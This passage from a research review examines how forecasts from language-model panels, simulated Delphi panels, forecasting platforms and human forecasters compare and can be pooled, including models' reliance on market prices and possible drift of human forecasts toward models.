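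The average of the four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the 12 separate forecasts in 31 of the 44 events. Comparing the two averages event by event gives a p-value of 0.0016. The paper also reports a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁸¹ from comparing many resampled crowds, but those crowds all forecast the same 44 events, so the event-level p-value is more reliable. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues warn that generating more answers from a model can make any true difference look as significant as a researcher likes.

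Discussion may have helped mainly by making the models more confident. The researchers scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the betting market's favourite, and favourites won 35 of the 44 events. Any process that moved the models towards the favourites would have scored well, so extremizing the 12 separate forecasts might have helped as much, but the researchers did not test this.

The groups' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from Polymarket's prices, which reflected injuries and recent results that the models had no data on. However, Google's Gemini model alone did significantly better than the discussing groups. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues point out that nobody could have picked it in advance, because the same model had been the weakest of the three at judging research papers. An organiser with each model's record on similar forecasting questions would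 be better able to choose.

The researchers also tested copies of one model, but only on other tasks. When estimating the number of disks in a jar, groups of different models beat the average of their own first estimates, but groups of copies did not. The same was true for 20 of the research papers. On the jar task, seeing each other's numbers improved the models' estimates, but conversation improved them more.

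### Giving the members different evidence

Copies of one model might benefit from talking if they had read different things. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* with three copies of GPT-5.4 mini on 250 Polymarket questions and 231 questions from FutureX, another forecasting benchmark. Each question came with a fixed set of documents. The researchers gave the most relevant half to all three copies and divided the rest among them. The copies then exchanged their reasons and the documents they cited, but not their probabilities.

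A simple model shows why this should help. Suppose a share *s* of the weight in each copy's error comes from the common documents and the rest from its private ones, and that the two kinds of error are unrelated and equally large. Then:

error correlation = *s*² / (*s*² + (1 − *s*)²)

The correlation is 1 when everything is shared, 0.84 when *s* is 0.7, and 0.5 when *s* is 0.5. Real copies are more alike than this because they also share a model. The table gives Brier scores before the researchers' final statistical correction.

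| What the three copies read and exchanged | Polymarket questions | FutureX questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same documents; numbers and reasons | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| Same documents; reasons only | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| Partly private documents; reasons only | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |
| Partly private documents; numbers only | 0.1687 | |
| Partly private documents; no discussion | 0.1698 | |
| No model: the overall share of "yes" outcomes as every forecast | 0.1782 | 0.2290 |

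When the copies read the same documents and saw each other's numerical forecasts, their disagreement fell by about three-quarters in one round and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. Li and colleagues attribute most of their method's advantage to private documents, but their results support this only on the FutureX questions, where private documents brought the whole gain and hiding the numbers barely mattered. On the Polymarket questions, hiding the numbers produced nearly all the gain, and private documents added almost nothing.

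The most useful comparison for choosing between pooling and deliberation is between model copies with private documents that discussed the questions and copies with private documents that did not. Discussion improved the score from 0.1698 to 0.1647, but the difference was not statistically significant. Averaging three forecasts based on different documents therefore did nearly as well as discussion.

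These were also weak forecasters. A constant forecast equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have beaten the copies that read the same documents and exchanged everything. The best panel improved on that constant forecast by about 8% on the Polymarket questions and 3% on FutureX.

A panel can also look better than a single model because its members together draw on more information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, controlled for this by giving every arrangement the same model, tools and instructions. They compared five ways of organising copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 Polymarket questions. No pairwise difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

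Alur and colleagues added a supervising agent that reconciles the forecasts of their ten language model copies without the copies talking to each other, and it also brought only a small gain.

### Simulated Delphi panels

*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025), an early simulation of a whole Delphi exercise, was qualitative. GPT-4o mini played experts with randomly assigned nationalities, educations and careers, and answered questions about the future of generative AI over five rounds. The researchers ran the exercise three times to see whether it gave similar results, but did not score them against events.

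In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) have five copies of one model play different experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. A model also acts as mediator, the facilitator's role in a human Delphi exercise. The method is for estimating quantities in risk models that nobody can observe directly, such as the chance that a cyberattack succeeds, so they tested it on related quantities with known answers and against human panels.

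The panel estimated the success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. For each estimate, the true rate was known but hidden from the panel, which saw the other agents' results. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the model, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other results was off by 12 to 20 points. However, the test used only one round, so it measured the accuracy of averaged separate estimates and did not test the Delphi feedback. Estimating an agent's score from other agents' scores is also easier than forecasting an event.

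The comparisons with people used two rounds. Two human panels had estimated the chance that someone with AI help could develop working malware, and their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel came within 5.0 points of one human panel, and the Claude panel came within 12.8. Both models' panels gave a median of about 65 mm for the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea level by 2050 under strong warming, while human experts gave 120 mm. Agreement with experts is weaker evidence of accuracy than forecasts scored against outcomes, because the experts may be wrong.

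In a study of ransomware attacks, the choice of model mattered more than the role it played. The table gives the average difference between estimates.

| Comparison | Before the mediator's summary | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Different experts played by the same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| The same expert played by different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

The summary nearly erased the differences between the imaginary experts, while the two models remained almost as far apart as before. A panel's final agreement is therefore a misleading sign of certainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and by the disagreement between models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, recommends putting simulated experts through a structured process such as Delphi. That may make their reasoning easier to check, but none of these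 tests shows that the extra rounds make the estimates more accurate.

A panel of language models, unlike a human panel, can be run again without remembering its first answers, which makes it useful for finding faults in a question. According to the briefing in the ransomware study, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question asked for the amount paid by those who pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the average over all victims, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the misunderstanding in the experts' written reasons, reworded the question and ran it again. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates then came within 6% of the human median.

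### Pooling without discussion

If most of the benefit comes from members who make different mistakes, combining their forecasts with a formula may provide that benefit without any conversation. But different models often make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an error correlation of 0.77 between models, so three models are worth little more than one independent forecaster.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested how best to divide five forecasts per question among four leading models and a smaller one that they had trained for forecasting. They tried all 101 permitted combinations on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination took two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, leaving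 out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other.

Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts were less like the others'. This fits the theory in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) that choosing the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent, but a less accurate, more varied set can do better if they are not. But the evidence is thin, because Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it and report no confidence intervals.

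Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, asked whether two weaker models could match a stronger one. They used ForecastBench data from 70 models in 16 groups, where all the models in a group had answered more than 1,000 of the same questions. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model. The researchers found these pairs from the test results, and with about 70 pairs per group, some would succeed by luck. They also picked the strongest model from the test results, which made it harder to beat.

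The success rate across all 1,121 pairs is more useful to someone who must choose a pair beforehand. With weights learned from other questions, 28% of pairs matched or beat the strongest model, compared with 6% with a simple average. Adding a third model helped in one more group, and adding a fourth and fifth brought no further benefit. The learned weights did not have to sum to 1, so they could also correct forecasts that were too high. For example, weights of 0.4 and 0.4 combine two forecasts of 50% into 40%. Peng and colleagues report that correcting single models in this way does not generally explain the gains.

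In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models, without web search, to forecast questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the simple average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313. Weights learned from earlier questions improved this to 0.241. The weights tended to be larger for models whose errors were unlike the others' (a correlation of 0.48) and were almost unrelated to accuracy (−0.08). Douven concludes that the benefit comes from diversity.

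But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which would have achieved most of the improvement. Douven also found a formula using only two models that scored 0.243 on the same questions. It converts the difference between their forecasts into a probability that is always between 27% and 73%. Much of the gain from learned weights may therefore have come from making overconfident models more cautious.

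His results also show that old questions can be badly misleading. On the original 208 questions, the average of the small models had a Brier score 36% higher (worse) than the average of the larger ones. On the 94 clean questions, the gap shrank to 9%, probably because the larger models had seen some of the earlier outcomes in training. An organiser who used old questions to set a model's weight would set it too high. Market prices were far more accurate than the models in any case. Even prices from the date when each model's training data ended had about half that model's Brier score.

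### What carries over to panels with people

The finding most likely to carry over to panels that include humans is that a new member helps by making different mistakes from the other members. An organiser who adds models to a human panel should choose models that have erred on different questions, and should not count several copies of one model as several members. Giving the humans and the model different information to read should also help. When the humans and the model discuss a question, exchanging reasons before probabilities may reduce herding.

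The size of any gain from discussion is much less likely to carry over to panels that include people. Simulated panellists answer the fifth round as readily as the first, while people get tired and drop out. People may also defer to a senior colleague or hold to a forecast they have defended in public. A model has no career at stake, though it can still move toward the majority view.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether models conform more or less than people. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models that could reliably solve a task alone adopted a group's wrong answer 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for people in Solomon Asch's experiment on judging the length of lines. The models conformed more on the tasks they found hardest, and forecasting questions are often hard. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared models that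 could see one another's recommendations with people choosing songs in an earlier experiment. The models' choices moved about nine times as far from their independent judgments as the people's did when the social cue was weak, and four times as far when it was strong. The tasks differed, so these ratios are rough.

People also know things that no document contains. A panel member who used to work at the central bank may know how its committee behaves when it is divided, and can explain this in discussion. Li and colleagues had to create private knowledge by giving each copy documents that any of the others could have read. Simulations may therefore understate how much a mixed panel could gain from discussion.

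## Evidence from forecasting platforms

For more than two years, forecasting platforms have recorded what people and models predicted on the same questions before anyone knew the answers. The records show how accurate each is now, which determines how much weight each should get in a pool. They also show models using human forecasts, and may show people using models, which would make the two sources less independent than they look.

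### How accurate each side is now

Metaculus runs a regular tournament series called FutureEval. In the spring 2026 round, it asked ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the platform, to forecast 99 questions that it also gave to 173 AI bots. The professionals had three days for each question. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus formed a team of ten bots based on their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

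The professionals could read one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments, so their median reflected deliberation. The bots forecast separately, and only the formula combined their forecasts.

The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. If the professionals gave that outcome 70%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it 57%, and −1 means they gave it just over 69%.

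| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer result with a p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table follows from that p-value and is wide enough that either team could be several points better. Four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

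The formula for the best weight gives equal weights to two forecasters with equally large errors, at any correlation between their errors below 1. An organiser with professionals of this quality and a team of the best bots should therefore start from an equal average. Weights fitted to mid-2025 data would now be far too low for the bots.

A team's score depends on which bots are in it. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams did worse as weaker bots were added. Averaging every available model with equal weights would lose most of the progress the best bots have made since 2025.

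Metaculus does not appear to have published a score for the professionals and the bots combined, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Under logarithmic scoring, the average of two probabilities always scores at least as well as the midpoint of their two scores. The gain over that midpoint grows with their disagreement, and is roughly the mean squared head-to-head score divided by 800. In spring, the two teams' scores typically differed by about 18 points on a question, which implies a gain of about 0.4. An equally weighted average would have trailed the professionals by half the 1.25-point gap between the teams, less the 0.4 gain, or about 0.2 points. In summer, if there were again about 100 shared questions, the typical difference was about 32 points, and the average would have finished about 1 point ahead of the professionals. A one-point gain is equivalent to raising the probability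 given to the actual outcome from 70% to a little under 71%.

Averaging the professionals' and bots' forecasts might still be worthwhile, because it limits the effect of a large error by either side. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a combination of experts and models in a tournament for predicting the success of ventures. The combined forecasts of the best human expert and the best of 20 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.67 with the results, lower than Gemini's alone. Combining every person and model also did worse than Gemini alone. But the researchers identified the best model from the results, which an organiser could not have done beforehand. They also used simple averages and voting rules, which in theory should do worse than the best source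 when it is much better than the others.

The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 finding that AI has reached parity with superforecasters depends on a less direct comparison. The top system on its ForecastBench leaderboard, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of whether it was as accurate as superforecasters. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. The tests therefore did not show a difference in accuracy between these systems and superforecasters, which is weaker than showing that they are equally accurate.

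The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and current systems have answered different questions. To compare them, the institute adjusts every score for question difficulty, but it warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The trend is clearer than the exact ranking. In October 2025, the best model's Brier score was 0.101 and the superforecasters' was 0.081. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026.

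People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 cup and an AI system came third. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, from October 2026, reports that AI systems took the top two places in the summer cup. With so few questions, luck heavily affects the rankings, so the cups add only a little evidence to the head-to-head results.

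These comparisons involve the best human forecasters, and most panels are weaker. On ForecastBench, the general public's median forecast fell from second place to 22nd in the year to October 2025. A panel of ordinary volunteers would therefore warrant much less than half the weight when pooled with a leading model.

A busy market is a much stronger source of human forecasts. Douven's crowd of models had about twice the market's Brier score, whereas other researchers found that models matched a human crowd. Douven attributes the difference to the human crowd in that research, which was made up of volunteers who each forecast at a single point in time, much as the models did. Traders keep reacting to news and to one another. Douven's models could not search the web, and the gap was much smaller for the system that Alur and colleagues pooled with market prices.

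### Models that use market prices

A model's forecast adds little to a market price if the model started from that price. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) explained why GPT-4.5 still led all other models, including newer ones, on ForecastBench's market questions. These questions come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and the prompts for that leaderboard include the platform's own forecast. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the platform forecasts. The two matched exactly on 26 of 122 questions and differed by a median of half a percentage point.

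Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, cites the 0.994 figure in *Not So Fast*, its reply to the parity claim. The figure originally comes from the institute, which described the copying as a shortcut that shows little about a model's abilities.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting the market price unchanged. The score is the *Brier Index*, which ForecastBench now publishes. It equals 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores about 50.

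| Forecaster, on market questions (August 2026) | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| The institute's basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the instructions | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters (July 2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the basic models were barely better than a forecaster who always answers 50%. They improved greatly when given the price, but would have done better still by submitting it unchanged. These models cannot search for news, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how much a stronger system depends on the price.

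The post's headline is that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the price they were shown. However, the test used the price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the one in the instructions and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). An entry that copied the older price exactly could fail this test. Comparing entries with the price in the instructions is fairer, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than that price.

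Only two entries, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017), beat the due-date price in an uncorrected test. Neither result is significant after correcting for the 527 entries tested. Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but the institute singled out Cassi's system because it had topped the same leaderboard, so selection could still explain part of its result.

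A forecast that closely matches the market price was not necessarily copied from it. In some of the top 30 entries, between 41% and 67% of forecasts are within half a point of the market price. But half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where two well-informed forecasters will often agree without any contact. Dominus makes no claim about how the matches arose.

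Cassi's system, one of the leading ones, first makes its own forecast and then compares it with the market price, according to the developers' description in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds). If the two differ significantly, a language model reviews the forecast and may adjust it. This step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. It is the advice format with the roles reversed, since the model receives the human forecast. In the silicon crowd study, a plain average was more accurate than this kind of revision. The post does not compare Cassi's review step with an average of its first forecast and the price.

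The superforecasters had also seen the market price, so their forecasts were not independent of it either. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." On the 57 market questions that have resolved, they scored 0.083 and the market's due-date price scored 0.100, so they seem to have added information beyond the price.

Copying distorts a pool's weights much as anchoring does. Suppose the market price implies an 80% chance of a rate cut, a panel forecasts 70%, and a model that copies the market price forecasts 80%. An organiser who averages the three gets about 77% and thinks each source has a third of the weight, but the market has two-thirds. The market's share is larger still if the panel also looked at the price. The organiser can avoid this by using a formula to pool the price with the forecast the model made before seeing it. Cassi's design makes that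 earlier forecast available in principle.

Good Judgment reports that the *Financial Times* compared an AI forecasting system with the market and with superforecasters on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did only as well as the market. According to its written reasons for one meeting, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Such a model would add almost nothing to a pool that already included the market's forecasts.

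Good Judgment also says that its superforecasters beat the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. One meeting is weak evidence. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was better by only 0.0064, and if the Fed had not cut, their log loss would have been infinite.

### People who use models

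The dependence could also run the other way, with human forecasts drifting toward the models' forecasts. Theodor Spiro looked for this on Metaculus in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Spiro first tested whether models share errors that they could pass on. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025, using only each question's title and background. Pairwise correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77.

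Part of that correlation exists only because events are unpredictable, and the crowd's score limits how large this part can be. On the 414 questions whose answers the models probably had not seen in training, the crowd's Brier score was 0.100 and the models' scores were between 0.212 and 0.248. Even if all of the crowd's error was unavoidable, the rest of the models' errors would still correlate at about 0.6. Some of this may be because none of the models could search for news, so they lacked the same information. The errors of models that search might be less correlated.

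Spiro then tested whether the human crowd's forecasts had moved toward the models' forecasts after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The test used a *within-question design*, which follows the same question across the launch, because questions from before and after the launch differ in topic and difficulty. For 179 questions that were open throughout, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after 1 February 2023.

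It had, slightly. The correlation between the crowd's movement and the direction of the models was 0.20, with a p-value of 0.007. But news could have moved the crowd in the same direction without any help from ChatGPT, since both the crowd and a good model should end up nearer the truth. Spiro therefore fitted an equation that separates the two:

change in the crowd's forecast = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − crowd's earlier forecast) + 0.023 × (models' forecast − crowd's earlier forecast)

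Suppose the crowd's forecast was 40% before the launch, the models' forecast was 70%, and the event eventually happened. The equation attributes a rise of 3.7 points to the crowd moving toward the outcome and 0.7 points to it moving toward the models' forecast, partly offset by a general downward drift of 1.5 points. The effect of the outcome was significantly different from zero, but the effect of the models' forecast was not (p = 0.36).

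This is a sensible design, but it would probably have missed a real effect. The 95% interval for the pull of the models runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the models' pull could be as strong as that of the truth. Spiro calculates that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found, and that about 500 questions would be enough for a good test. The reported standard error implies that a good test would need nearer 1,300 questions.

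A larger problem is that Spiro's forecasts came from models that were current in 2025, some of which may have had access to the outcomes. Forecasters in the winter of 2022–23 would have been consulting the first version of ChatGPT, which could have given quite different answers. Measuring the pull toward the wrong model tends to make any influence look smaller. The equation also attributes any movement in the right direction to the truth, even when good advice from ChatGPT caused it.

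Few forecasters can have made ChatGPT part of their routine within two months of its launch. The Metaculus crowd is also skilled, and its published forecast is a median, so a minority of forecasters copying ChatGPT would hardly change it. The result is weak evidence about less expert forecasters, or about any forecasters in 2026.

A third analysis suggests that people and models could share errors without contact. Spiro grouped the questions into five subjects and compared the models' average bias in each with the crowd's. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch, the two sets of biases had a correlation of 0.87. Both the models and the crowd overestimated the chance of technology events by 25 points on average. The models may have learned people's habits of judgment from people's writing. On the 60 questions that resolved after the launch, the correlation was −0.28, but with so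 few questions and only five subjects, the change could easily be due to chance.

de Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and to supplement their own analysis. If Metaculus's professionals do so, the human median already includes some of the bots' evidence, which makes it harder to tell how much of the narrowing gap between bots and professionals is due to better bots. Metaculus could find out by asking its professionals to log when they consult a model, then comparing the questions on which they did with those on which they didn't.

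### What people still add

Good Judgment argues that the best forecasts come from experts and AI together. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, and again in its reply to the parity claim, the firm gives three reasons to doubt that the models have caught up with superforecasters. First, the human baseline dates from 2024. Second, the superforecasters behind it worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to the firm's usual method. Third, many of the questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from databases, whereas the firm's clients ask about new situations with little data.

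The first objection is right, and the institute acknowledges it in its caveats. The second is now somewhat weaker, because Metaculus's professionals could discuss every question, as a team would, and the best bots had still nearly caught up with them by 2026. The professionals had only three days for each question, though, so months of updating might still give a human team an advantage. The firm also cited the professionals' large lead in earlier Metaculus tournaments, but the spring and summer rounds have since superseded those results.

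The objection about the questions is harder to settle, because evidence on unusual questions is naturally scarce. Good Judgment says language models have not equalled its superforecasters in its client work, but it admits the sample is small, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Neither post gives a score for experts and AI combined, so the case for combining them rests on argument.

Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. The strongest are specialised systems from startups, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. A team of superforecasters charges thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas an AI system can answer almost any question on demand.

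De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He explains the change by saying that people often rely on judgment because analysis would take too long, while a machine can do the analysis. Preseen's system read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government documents for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville also says that AI systems cannot open some web pages that people can, are sometimes too confident, and miss connections that other forecasters make. A person who reads the model's reasons could catch some of these mistakes, whereas averaging the forecasts would only reduce their effect.

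Alexander is confident only about traditional questions. A *conditional* question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as whether unemployment will rise this year if the central bank cuts its rate in March. About a year before the essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions. The experts Alexander consulted thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters, but would not guess how they compared with an ordinary intelligent person.

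A *causal* question is harder still. The bank may cut because it expects unemployment to rise, so unemployment could well be higher after a cut even if the cut kept it lower than it would otherwise have been. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the cut, so nobody can score a causal forecast in the usual way. The institute is trying to get around this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

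Good Judgment's clients are likely to ask conditional and causal questions, because a decision depends on what each option would lead to. An organiser has no scores for setting a model's weight on these questions. Byun and Wilder analysed this situation and found that adding a model of unknown quality to a good human forecaster is safe only under strict conditions. This is a reason to keep the human forecast separate on such questions until the institute's new benchmark provides some data.

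Human forecasts sometimes fail where the models do. Alexander's other exception is progress in AI, which the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI solved one within months. When both sources are wrong in the same direction, no weighting of the two can correct the error. In this case, a discussion between them would probably have ended in agreement on a number close to 5%.
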